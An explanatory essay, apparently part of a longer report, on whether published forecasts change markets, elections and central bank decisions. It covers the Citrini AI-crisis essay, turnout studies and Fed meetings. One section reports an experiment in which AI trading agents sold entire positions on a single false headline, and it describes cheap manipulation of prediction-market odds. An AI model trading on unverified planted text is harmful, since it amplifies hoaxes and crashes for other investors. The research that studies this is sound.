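On Sunday, February 22, 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written with Alap Shah in the form of a memo from June 2028. In the story, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes it in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, consumers stop spending and the S&P 500 stock index falls 38%. The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, described the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction".

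US shares fell sharply the next day. DePorre (2026) reported in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down* that the Dow Jones index lost more than 800 points and only 27% of shares rose. DoorDash, American Express and the investment firms KKR and Blackstone each lost more than 8%, while Visa, Mastercard and Uber lost at least 3%. Software companies such as Asana, DocuSign and Zscaler also fell heavily. Reported figures differ somewhat. Linas put DoorDash's fall at 6.6% in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter.

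The pattern of losses suggests that the essay contributed to them. It had named payment companies, delivery platforms and business software as victims of AI, and all three groups fell. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, shared the essay, and according to Linas, 16 million people read it on X.

The selling had other possible causes. On the same Monday, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could automate much of the work of analyzing programs in COBOL, an old programming language that many large organizations still use. IBM, which earns high margins from maintaining such systems, fell by nearly 12%, the largest loss in the Dow. Investors had also been nervous about AI for weeks. DePorre called the essay the main reason for the selling, but also described it as a spark landing on kindling that had been building up. Bloomberg's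 *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) was more cautious, saying that the dip may have been the first "partly caused" by self-published fiction.

Tariff news could also explain the pattern, but it fits less well. New tariffs should hurt importers such as retailers and Apple, but DePorre lists both among the day's safe havens.

An event study could narrow down the causes. Researchers would estimate how each share normally moves with the overall market, subtract the expected move from Monday's change, and compare companies named in the essay with similar companies it didn't mention. This would remove the effect of news that moved all shares alike. It would not separate the essay's effect from that of the Anthropic announcement for companies exposed to both, or the effect of the essay's arguments from that of the publicity around them. The timing doesn't help much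 either, because exchanges were closed when the essay appeared and Monday's opening prices reflected a whole weekend of news. There was also only one Citrini essay, whereas researchers had hundreds of *Mad Money* recommendations, each tied to a particular hour.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses event studies to examine announcements of new AI abilities, the kind of news that hurt IBM's share price, but describes the results as exploratory.

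People also disagree about whether the essay contained information or merely caused alarm. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the economic data contradicted it. Job advertisements for software engineers, for example, were up 11% from a year earlier. In September, Citrini (2026) wrote in *Agentic Reality* that the essay hadn't predicted whether the market would rise or fall, but that a series of such selloffs would gradually price in the most likely disruptions. If Citadel was right, the shares should have recovered from the essay's effect, whereas Citrini's view implies that some of the fall should have lasted. It is hard to tell from later prices who was right, because news about AI has kept arriving.

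The disclaimer evidently didn't stop people from reacting. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of listeners despite occasional reminders that it was a drama.

The essay could strongly influence whether DoorDash closed lower on Monday, but not whether the S&P 500 would be 38% below its peak in June 2028.

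### When the readers are machines

AI trading agents can react to text within minutes, and many may react in the same way. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Wang and Saxena gave three language models a position of 300 shares in a company, recent prices and, in half of the cases, a single false, unsourced headline about regulators investigating the company's accounts. Each model made 324 decisions to buy, sell or hold.

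| Model | Cases with the headline in which it sold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% |

When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Without the headline, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded at all.

Wang and Saxena also tested the three models on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold everything in response to a fake press release about the technology company Emulex, which had cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. When shown a false report of an attack on the White House, which hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, DeepSeek and Gemini almost always sold, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always held and explained that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet referred to "the President", but in only 28% when the tweet named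 Barack Obama, apparently because it recognized the old hoax.

The experiment tested alarming news reports, not forecasts. A model that sells after reading about an alleged investigation might not sell after reading a forecast that gives a 30% chance of one. The models were also prompted for an immediate order, and none of the three is among the strongest now available. Still, the results show that some models will act on a single unverified sentence, so the outcome elasticity of a price question could be higher when such models hold many of the shares.

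To test the combined effect of many agents, Wang and Saxena put copies of this behavior, taken from real models' trading decisions, into a simulated market for one thinly traded share. The fake headline lowered the price by 0.1% on its own, but by about 9.6% with 400 agents. The price then recovered within minutes as other simulated traders bought the cheap shares. A crash that short could determine whether a share trades below a given level during the day, but would hardly affect its closing price. When the agents needed a second source before acting, the headline had no effect beyond the original 0.1%.

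Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate how much AI could worsen extreme losses across the financial system. In their model, AI traders receive similar signals, their trades move prices, and the new prices feed back into what the systems predict. The strength of this loop is *r*, and losses grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*), the same sum that describes people copying one another in a bank run. With *r* between 0.15 and 0.35, losses are 18% to 54% larger. Only some of the figures behind this result are observations:

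| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 investment managers, 2013–2024 | Observed in regulatory filings |
| AI used by about 70% of institutions, signal correlation of about 0.60, feedback strength of about 0.28 | Estimated from data using the model's assumptions |
| Extreme losses 18–54% larger | Generated by the model, not observed |

The 70% figure is especially uncertain because Meng and Chen infer it from the growing similarity of managers' portfolios, which can also have causes unrelated to AI, such as the popularity of index funds. They base the feedback estimate on how long prices differ from underlying values, and acknowledge that showing a causal effect would require an outside event that interrupted the AI predictions.

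## Do published election forecasts change turnout or votes?

Polls and forecasts can change turnout, but the evidence conflicts on which side benefits. They are unlikely to change who wins unless the race is close.

Readers can't move an election result as directly as a share price, because each voter has only one vote, and many will cast it for the same party whatever the forecast. A forecast can change the winner only if it influences many people, and affects one side's supporters more than the other's.

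### Bandwagons, underdogs and strategic voting

The *bandwagon effect* occurs when voters join the side that is ahead, and the *underdog effect* when they rally to the side that is behind. In both cases, people may switch sides, or one side's existing supporters may become more likely to vote. *Strategic voting* occurs when people whose preferred candidate has little chance of winning vote for another candidate who could win. People may also stay home when a race looks decided, because their votes seem unlikely to matter.

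| Reaction to a forecast | Effect on the result | Sign of α |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | The leader gains | Positive |
| Underdog | The leader loses support | Negative |
| Strategic voting | Candidates with little chance lose support | Positive for them, either for the leader |
| Staying at home because the race looks decided | Depends on whose supporters stay at home | Either, or zero if both sides do so equally |

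The leader can lose from strategic voting if supporters of weaker candidates unite behind the runner-up.

### Win probabilities and vote shares

A candidate whom polls put at 55% of the vote may have an 87% chance of winning, and the second number makes the race look much more decided. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans projections for an imaginary Senate race. People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected, on average, a share of 56.5%, while those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected 64.6%. Among people who saw only a probability, 8.6% estimated a vote share within one point of that probability, so they had probably confused the two.

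About 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever projection they saw. Because people can say they would vote in a survey without having to do it, Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned each person to one of two teams. Players could pay $1 to vote, which they were told would raise their team's chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

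Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when a team's forecast chance of winning was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect, but they ranged only from 40% to 60%. The estimated drop in voting for each point from 50% was similar, at 0.17 points for probabilities and 0.13 for vote shares. Probabilities may therefore discourage voting mainly because they are usually much further from 50% than vote shares are.

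Players on the leading and trailing teams reacted about equally, so the game doesn't show that forecasts help either side. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts could still have hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because they were more prominent in media with liberal audiences. Forecasters gave her a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Wisconsin by 0.8. The explanation is plausible, but nobody observed how those states would have voted without the forecasts.

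AI forecasters normally publish probabilities, so their election forecasts would also tend to make races look more decided than polls do.

### Voting when the result is already known

The largest effect on turnout comes from France. Until 2005, people in its western overseas territories, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, could still vote in presidential elections after television channels projected the winner at 8 p.m. Paris time. A reform then moved their voting to Saturday, the day before the mainland voted.

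*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with France's eastern ones, where people had always voted before the projections. Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west, but only from 55% to 64% in the east. From this difference, Morton and colleagues estimate that knowing the projected result had lowered turnout by about 11 points, though other versions of their calculation give about 6 to 14 points. The reform had no significant effect on turnout in parliamentary elections, where the territories choose their own representatives, so the mainland's results don't settle the local race.

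Morton and colleagues also found a bandwagon effect, in which those who did vote were more likely to choose the projected winner. However, the projections were far more certain than an ordinary forecast, typically coming within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. The western territories also had only about 1.5% of French voters, so even a large change in their behavior could hardly affect the national result.

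In 2017, Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before French polling stations had closed. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout then fell by 3 to 4 points.

### Swiss polls and the trailing side

Polls published before a vote are more like the forecasts an AI would publish. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, studied 52 Swiss referendum votes. The final national poll usually came out 11 days before voting day, when people could already vote by post. The canton of Geneva recorded how many ballots arrived each day, so the researchers could see whether that number changed immediately after each poll.

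A poll that was closer by one standard deviation raised turnout by 0.4 points on each of the next three days. Total turnout was still higher on voting day, so people weren't just voting earlier. Campaigns also bought more newspaper advertisements after close polls, but only from the third day, too late to explain the initial increase in turnout.

Newspaper coverage of the polls also affected turnout. Across Switzerland, turnout rose more in cantons whose newspapers covered close polls more. Editors might cover polls more when local readers are already interested, which would make the effect of coverage look larger than it was. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore also looked at newspapers that people read in one canton but were sold mainly in another. Turnout was also higher when those newspapers covered close polls more.

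Close polls helped the trailing side. They raised turnout more in municipalities that leaned towards that side, and its share of the vote there was also higher. Bursztyn and colleagues then simulated how the referendums would have ended with different polls. Several outcomes changed, including some on immigration, pensions and corporate taxation. These results are only simulated, but they suggest that a modest effect on turnout can decide a close vote.

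### Why the studies disagree

Some experiments have found little or no effect on turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) gave voters polls showing either a close race or a less close one. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race, but the two groups were about equally likely to vote. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for US state governors also found little relationship between the polls people received and whether they voted.

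One explanation is that people vote for reasons other than the chance of deciding the result. Someone who votes out of habit or duty may fully believe a forecast and still vote.

The two groups may also have had similar beliefs by the time they voted. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people in such experiments can see other polls in the news, which may remove the difference the researchers created. Gerber and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on how much their polls changed beliefs. A poll that everyone sees on television also differs from one a researcher sends to an individual, because voters may discuss the televised poll with one another.

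Some voters may never have read the information. In earlier experiments that Westwood and colleagues review, telephone calls about close polls raised turnout among people who answered, but postcards didn't. Researchers couldn't check whether anyone had read the postcards.

The wording of the messages is another problem. A message that stresses how close a race is may persuade people to vote because the message is more exciting, even if it doesn't change their beliefs about the race. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) raise this objection to some earlier field experiments in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They did find that such messages increased turnout in their own experiments.

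Laboratory studies can easily control what people know, but their participants vote in a game with small payments, without party loyalty or a sense of duty. Information about which side is ahead also tends to help the leader in these studies, unlike in the Swiss referendums. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2018 laboratory experiment by Marina Agranov and colleagues in which people were more likely to vote when their own side's predicted lead was larger. Klor and Winter, in *On Public Opinion Polls and Voter Turnout*, found that turnout was higher in closely divided groups. Telling these groups how opinion was divided made members of the slightly larger team more likely to vote relative to members of the smaller team.

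Evidence from real elections doesn't settle the disagreement. The French evidence points to a bandwagon effect and the Swiss evidence to an underdog effect, but the French voters knew the result was practically certain, while the Swiss voters could still change it. Supporters of a trailing side have more reason to make an effort when they can still win.

### From turnout to the chance of winning

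Suppose that 60% of each candidate's supporters normally vote, and a forecast lowers this to 59% among one candidate's supporters. In an evenly divided electorate, that candidate loses about 0.8 points of margin. If final margins again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points, the candidate's chance of winning changes as follows:

| Candidate's expected lead | Normal chance of winning | If only this candidate's supporters vote less | If both sides vote less |
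|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| 3 points | 84% | 76% | 84% |
| 10 points | 99.96% | 99.89% | 99.96% |

If turnout falls equally on both sides, neither candidate benefits, but the answer to a question such as "Will turnout exceed 59.5%?" changes in all three races. A published forecast can therefore affect the answers to questions about turnout more than the answers to questions about the winner.

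People are most likely to stay at home when a race looks safe. This hardly affects the result if the race really is safe, so the greater risk is a forecast that makes a close race look decided.

The results of Westwood's game suggest roughly how a one-point turnout gap between the two sides could arise. An 84% forecast, 34 points above even, would lower voting by about 5.8 points among those who saw it. If 30% of the leader's supporters but only 13% of the opponent's saw it, turnout would fall by about 1.7 points among the leader's supporters and 0.8 among the opponent's. Publishing 84% instead of 50% would then reduce the leader's chance of winning by nearly 8 points, a response slope of about −0.2.

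That slope is probably too steep for most elections. It assumes that real voters respond as strongly as players in a game, and that the forecast's audience strongly favors one side. If the audience were evenly divided, the slope would be close to zero.

### Donors, volunteers and candidates who drop out

A forecast can also affect an election by influencing the much smaller group of people who fund and run campaigns. A candidate with poor odds may receive less money, advertise less and become even less likely to win. Santa Clara University's *The Viability Trap* argues that low market odds can reduce candidates' news coverage and resources, but does not measure the effect. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) adds that odds can influence people by indicating what others will believe and do. A donor who likes a candidate may hold back after seeing low odds, expecting other donors to do the same.

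Donors who want to change the result have more reason to give to a close race than to a safe one, so a forecast near 50% could bring in money for both sides. Volunteers might respond similarly, but there is even less evidence about them. Campaign professionals may distrust the odds. In August, Kennard (2026) reported in *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* that political operatives were advising campaigns not to rely on prediction markets.

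A candidate who drops out because of a forecast of defeat makes that forecast self-fulfilling. There is no good evidence of how often this happens, but voters clearly respond to withdrawals that happen before they vote. Morton and colleagues describe a study of California's 2008 presidential primaries, in which some small precincts required everyone to vote by post. Candidates who had withdrawn before election day received a larger share of the vote there than in precincts where people could choose when to vote. Barack Obama, then the frontrunner, did worse in the postal precincts, which suggests that later voters elsewhere may have supported him because he was ahead.

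### Market odds in the 2026 midterms

Prediction-market odds reached far more voters in the November 2026 US midterms than in any earlier election. CNN, CNBC and Fox had agreements with Kalshi, and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, had one with Polymarket. *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?* (Yoon, 2026) reports that people had bet more than $220 million on the midterms by October.

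Most viewers probably knew little about where the numbers came from. Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* reports a survey of 2,000 Americans in which 19% said they had bet on a prediction market, but 57% had little or no familiarity with them. People who don't know how a market works may struggle to tell whether its odds reflect thousands of traders or only a few.

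The best evidence on voters from this election is about their beliefs. *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) describes a survey, supported by the Brennan Center for Justice, in which market odds shifted people's views of which candidates were electable. Yoon notes that this happened even though voters were deeply sceptical of the markets. Views on electability could affect votes most in primaries, where people often choose between several candidates they like. But Gerber's experiments show that people's beliefs about a race can change without changing their behavior. Nobody seems to have measured whether the odds changed turnout or votes in November.

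Election officials were worried that published forecasts might change turnout or votes. Jared DeMarinis, who runs elections in Maryland, told the news agency AFP that lopsided odds could depress turnout, and he banned poll workers from betting on elections, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026).

When a favorite loses, it is hard to tell from the result alone whether the forecast contributed to the loss or was simply wrong. In August, Francesca Hong lost Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor despite being the overwhelming market favorite, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*. Her high odds may have made her supporters complacent. But Fortune (2026) noted that the polls were also far off, so the traders may simply have relied on bad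 information.

Odds could also affect whether people trust an election result after they have voted. In June, markets favored the Republican Spencer Pratt to reach the second round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. When he didn't, online influencers cited the odds as evidence of fraud, some in posts labeled as paid partnerships.

### How much money it takes to move the odds

*เปิดด้านมืด ‘ตลาดเดิมพัน’*, an August 2026 article in the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews, reported that a few hundred dollars could be enough to move political odds by ten percentage points. The article draws on Bloomberg reporting. Its example is a CNN segment on who would become the next Speaker of the House of Representatives, which used odds from a Kalshi market with only $16,000 in total trading.

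The ten-point figure comes from the order books of markets of similar size. An order book lists the bets that traders are offering to make, so it shows how much someone would have to spend to use up the offers near the current price. The figure is an estimate of what a bettor could do in a comparable market, not a report that anyone had moved the odds CNN showed.

Other evidence suggests that most midterm markets were easy to move, though not always that cheaply. Yoon cites research finding that a $3,500 bet could move the price by at least five cents in 97% of them. The markets also depended on few people. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) covers 7,466 markets on congressional races up to August 10 and reports that 1% of Polymarket accounts placed 68% of the money bet there.

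Kalshi replies that other traders cancel out manipulation because they can profit by betting against odds that are wrong. This can work, but sometimes only after the false odds have spread. After Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the race for governor of California, one Polymarket user bet more than $44,000 that he would win. According to bangkokbiznews, his odds rose to 96% while his support in polls was about 4%. Other traders gradually brought his odds down, but by then the *New York Post* and the *California Post* had reported a surge in support for him.

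False information can move the odds too. In August, the firm Median Strategies admitted that its poll of the Los Angeles mayoral race was fake. Dayen (2026) argued in *Fake Poll Scandal Has All the Earmarks of a Pump-and-Dump Scheme* that a fake poll is how someone would rig a political prediction market.

An honest mistake in a forecast can also move markets. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues found that, within minutes, the odds of a Republican House on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50% and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Most people had already voted, so the error could do little to the election.

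## When do central banks, governments and companies act on published expectations?

Companies sometimes change their plans because of a share price, and bank regulators watch prices closely. At every meeting since 2022 that researchers have checked, the US Federal Reserve set the interest rate that Kalshi traders had thought most likely the day before. This is weak evidence that the odds influenced its decisions.

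A forecast may only have to sway a committee of about a dozen people to change an interest rate, whereas it would have to sway many voters to change who wins an election. The committee's staff follow such forecasts, and its members usually have weeks to act. Reach and lead time are therefore high, and exposure depends mainly on how much a forecast would change the officials' decision.

How central banks, governments and companies react to a forecast depends on what it is about. A forecast of their own decision, such as the chance of a rate cut, tends to be self-fulfilling, because officials who dislike surprising people have a reason to do what people expect. But if the forecast is of a problem they are responsible for, such as high inflation, they have a reason to prevent it, so the forecast tends to be self-defeating.

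### Why inflation forecasts can stop being useful

A central bank tries to keep inflation near a target, often 2%, mainly by changing interest rates. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so people spend less and prices rise more slowly. Rate changes take time to work, so the bank has to act on expected inflation. It could raise rates whenever private forecasters expect inflation above the target.

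Bernanke and Woodford identified a circularity in this plan in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Forecasters who expect the bank to succeed will forecast 2% whatever is happening in the economy, so the bank can no longer use their forecasts to decide when to act.

A small example, much simpler than their model, shows the problem. Suppose an oil shortage will push inflation to 5% if the bank does nothing, and forecasters know this. For every point by which the published forecast *F* exceeds 2%, the bank raises rates enough to lower inflation by *b* points. Inflation will then be

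inflation = 5 − *b* × (*F* − 2)

The forecast is accurate if inflation turns out to equal *F*, which happens when *F* = 2 + 3/(1 + *b*).

| Strength of the bank's reaction (*b*) | Accurate forecast | Effect on inflation of a forecast 0.2 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | None |
| 1 | 3.5% | −0.2 points |
| 4 | 2.6% | −0.8 points |
| 9 | 2.3% | −1.8 points |

When the bank reacts more strongly, the forecast reveals less about the oil shortage and a small error does more harm. When *b* is 9, a shortage that would add three percentage points to inflation adds only 0.3 points to the forecast, a change that is easy to mistake for an ordinary forecasting error.

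If the bank insists on keeping the forecast at exactly 2%, no forecast can be accurate. A forecast of 2% would give the bank no reason to act, and inflation would then reach 5%. Similarly, in Bernanke and Woodford's full model, strict targeting of private forecasts typically rules out any consistent set of expectations. Looser rules for reacting to forecasts often have the opposite problem of allowing several consistent sets, much as three different forecasts could have been accurate in the bank-run example.

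They answer that a central bank needs its own model of the economy. It can still use private forecasters' knowledge by putting their estimates of the underlying shocks into that model, as Woolsey (2011) explains in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*. In the example, forecasters would tell the bank that the oil shortage will add three points to inflation, which is true however the bank responds. An inflation forecast that assumes unchanged interest rates would be just as useful, but Alexander thought AI forecasters were weaker on conditional questions like this.

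Some central banks publish their own forecasts and use them to set policy. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* gives the Bank of England and the central banks of Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as examples. Their forecasts already account for the rate changes they plan to make. If such a forecast shows inflation returning to 2%, the bank intends to bring that about.

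### How far to rely on the market

Central banks also learn from market prices, where the same circularity arises. *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices* (Morris and Shin, 2018) calls this the "reflection problem". The name comes from the economist Paul Samuelson's comparison with a monkey that sees its reflection in a mirror for the first time and reacts to it.

In the model, each trader has some private information about the economy, and all have heard the same popular story about it. The central bank bases its policy partly on the traders' average view and partly on its own surveys. Traders care mostly about guessing what the bank will do. The more the bank relies on their average view, the more each trader has to guess what the others think. The popular story is a good guide to what others think, so traders give their private information less weight.

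Morris and Shin work through a case in which traders' private information is twice as precise as either the popular story or the bank's surveys, and traders care only about matching the bank. If λ is the weight that the bank gives to the market, the weight of private information in the traders' average view is 2(1 − λ) / (1 + 2(1 − λ)). Their formulas give these results:

| Bank's weight on the market (λ) | Weight of private information in traders' average view | Bank's expected squared error |
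|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1.00 |
| 0.63 | 42% | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 36% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

A central bank that follows the market completely does as badly as one that ignores it, but a mixture of the two removes almost three-quarters of the error. The best weight on the market is 0.63, if the bank can commit to it in advance. A bank that can't commit ends up at 0.71, because once traders have formed their views, it is tempted to give those views slightly more weight. Traders foresee this and reveal less of what they know.

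Central bank officials who consulted the price of inflation swaps may have been partly reading traders' guesses about their own next move. In these contracts, one side pays a fixed amount and the other pays an amount that depends on inflation, so the price indicates what investors expect inflation to be. Shin observed that this price began to move in lockstep with ordinary bond yields, especially after 2014. One possible reason is that traders knew central banks were watching the price, so when it fell, they expected lower interest rates and bought bonds, which pushed bond yields down too.

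### Why central banks avoid surprises

Unexpected central bank decisions move markets much more than expected ones do. Ben Bernanke, then a Fed governor, described his research with Kenneth Kuttner on this in a 2004 speech, *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices*. An unexpected rise of 0.25 percentage points in the Fed's interest rate typically lowered US share prices by about 1%, while a rise that investors expected had essentially no effect.

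A central bank that dislikes such swings may change rates in small steps. *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy* (Stein and Sunderam, 2018) presents a model in which investors' reactions undo part of the benefit of moving gradually. Suppose the Fed decides that rates should eventually be one point higher, but begins with a quarter of a point to avoid alarming bond investors. Investors who know its habits will expect further increases, so bond prices will fall by more than a quarter-point increase would otherwise justify. In the model, the public would gain from a central bank that worried less about upsetting bond investors.

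Ben Bernanke warned that trying to meet the market's expectations "quickly degenerates into a hall of mirrors", and said that the Fed should use them mainly to check whether investors had understood its plans. In her 2020 speech *Hall of Mirrors*, Loretta Mester of the Cleveland Fed described the dilemma officials face when investors expect lower rates than officials think wise. Meeting those expectations is bad policy and could destabilize the economy later, but disappointing investors risks volatile markets and makes borrowing more expensive than officials intended.

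Expectations can also influence a decision by changing the economy. In the model in *Monetary Policy with Opinionated Markets* (Caballero and Simsek, 2022), investors disagree with the Fed about future demand and therefore expect it to make mistakes. If they think it will keep rates too high, for example, share prices and spending may fall today. The Fed then has a reason to lower rates, which partly accommodates the investors' view even though the Fed considers it wrong.

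A committee that dislikes surprises could choose a different interest rate because of what traders expect. In an invented example, a committee has to choose between 4% and 4.25%, and thinks 4.1% would be ideal. It measures the harm of each choice by the squared distance from the ideal, which is 0.01 for 4% and 0.0225 for 4.25%, so on this measure it prefers 4%. But because it also dislikes surprises, it adds 0.02 times the probability that traders gave to the other rate. If traders give 4% a 10% chance and 4.25% a 90% chance, the total is 0.028 for 4% and 0.0245 for 4.25%, so the committee chooses 4.25%.

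In this example, the committee chooses the lower rate if traders give it more than a 19% chance, and the higher rate if they give it less. If traders are sure of either rate, the committee chooses it, so either forecast would prove accurate. But if the ideal rate were 4.02%, the committee would choose 4% whatever traders expected. As with elections, a forecast is most likely to change the outcome when the decision is close.

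### Do rate decisions follow the odds?

*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Fed staff working paper, compares Kalshi's odds with the Fed's decisions since 2022. At every meeting, the Fed chose the rate that traders had considered most likely the day before. The Fed schedules eight meetings a year, so this covers about 30 decisions. About 150 days ahead, Kalshi's errors were similar to those of the professionals the New York Fed surveys.

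On the eve of a Fed meeting, the average rate implied by Kalshi's odds was as accurate as the older market in interest rate futures, with an average error of 0.01 percentage points for both. Kalshi's perfect record is based on the outcome its traders favored, while a futures price gives only an average of the possible rates, which can't exactly match the decision when traders are split. Kalshi's advantage comes from a single meeting, in September 2024, when traders were split between a cut of 0.25 points and one of 0.5 points. Kalshi traders favored the larger cut, and the Fed made it.

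Kalshi would have a perfect record if officials always did what traders expected, or if officials ignored the odds and traders predicted their decisions correctly. There is clear evidence that officials influence the odds. Before the Fed's July 2025 meeting, the odds of a rate cut rose to 25% after remarks by Fed governors Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman. They fell again when June employment figures were stronger than expected, and the Fed left rates unchanged.

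Economic news also influences both the odds and the decision. Diercks and colleagues found that when annual inflation was 0.1 percentage points higher than economists had expected, the interest rate that Kalshi traders expected after the next meeting rose by 0.03 to 0.04 percentage points that day. Fed officials see the same figures and may well draw the same conclusion without looking at Kalshi.

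The odds just before a meeting are an especially poor test of whether officials follow expectations, because officials who plan to defy expectations can prepare investors first. If traders expect a cut a month ahead and several officials then speak against one, the odds will probably have changed by the time the committee meets. The decision would then match the final odds even though officials had rejected the earlier forecast. Officials also don't always give way or prepare investors. Bernanke and Kuttner could measure the effect of surprises only because the Fed had sometimes set a rate that the futures market didn't expect.

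A better test would be to find cases where the odds moved for reasons unrelated to the economy or officials' plans, such as a large mistaken trade, and check whether the decision moved with them. Even a positive result might apply only to close decisions.

Diercks and colleagues, who give their own views and not the Fed's, argue that the Fed should find Kalshi's markets useful. Before Kalshi, there were no market prices for forecasts of US unemployment or economic growth. Its odds also show the chance of extreme outcomes, not just an average. In early July 2025, traders gave about a 40% chance that the economy would grow by less than 1% that year. If officials did rely on such odds, the ones for growth and unemployment would have the same circularity as private inflation forecasts.

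### What managers learn from share prices

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012) explain in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* why managers can learn from this price, even though they usually know more about their company than any single investor does. Suppose a manager announces a plan to buy another company. Whether the plan is good depends partly on what the other company is worth on its own, how well the businesses fit together and where the industry is heading. Some of the many investors who trade the shares may know things that the manager and the manager's advisers missed. If the buyer's shares fall after the announcement, the manager may decide the deal is a mistake and cancel it.

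Managers do seem to learn from the market's reaction to their plans. Luo (2005), in *Do Insiders Learn from Outsiders?*, found that the market's reaction to a merger announcement predicts whether the companies go on to complete the deal. Luo concludes that this is not explained by investors foreseeing the cancellation, or by their spotting a bad deal that managers would have recognized anyway. The relationship also varied with the type of deal in a way that suggests companies learn more from the market when canceling is easier, although companies can also cancel such deals more easily for any other reason.

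Kau, Linck and Rubin (2008), in *Do Managers Listen to the Market?*, likewise found that managers were more likely to cancel an investment if the market reacted badly to it. Managers responded more when large shareholders owned more of the company and when the chief executive's pay depended more on performance. An older theory holds that overconfident managers ignore the market, and these results suggest that some do when shareholders and pay put little pressure on them to respond.

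It is less clear that managers who respond to share prices make better decisions. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen found no evidence that share price reactions to acquisition announcements reflect the value the deals create. If they are right, some managers cancel good deals because of a poor signal. This matters little for a question such as "Will this merger close by June?", because even a misleading price can change the answer.

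The best causal evidence comes from takeovers. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, in a separate study also called *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, used the share sales that mutual funds have to make when their investors withdraw money. Those sales can lower a company's share price even if nothing about the company has changed. A fall in valuation from the top quarter of the range to the bottom quarter raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, when the average chance was 6%. Earlier studies found only a weak relationship because share prices also rise when investors expect a takeover, which hides the effect of low prices.

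A low share price attracts buyers by making the company cheaper, so the study doesn't show that they learned anything from the price. A published forecast that a company will do badly could therefore invite a takeover if it lowered the share price, but might not if investors ignored the forecast.

### When prices mislead managers

Bond and colleagues review models in which managers who want a high share price ignore their own better information and choose the strategy that investors expect. A forecast that a company will expand into China could then be self-fulfilling even if its managers privately thought the expansion unwise.

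Traders can also exploit a manager who learns from the share price. In one model, a trader with no information pushes the price down by short selling. The manager takes the fall as bad news and cancels a profitable project, which lowers the company's value and earns the trader a profit. Pushing the price up doesn't work the same way. It may cause the company to invest too much, which also lowers its value, but this trader owns the shares and loses money.

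A price can also be accurate but useless to the manager. Suppose a company will build a factory only if its share price suggests that the factory would be profitable. If investors expect no factory, they have no reason to study whether it would be profitable, so the manager learns nothing from the price and the company doesn't build, as investors expected. If they had studied the project, the price could have shown that it was worth building, and that forecast could also have been correct. Bond and colleagues therefore distinguish prices that correctly forecast a company's value from prices that reveal what its managers need to know.

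### Governments and bank regulators

Bond and colleagues cite evidence that bank regulators follow market prices closely. After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists proposed that regulators rely on prices even more. But a regulator who might rescue a bank faces much the same circularity as a central bank that watches inflation forecasts.

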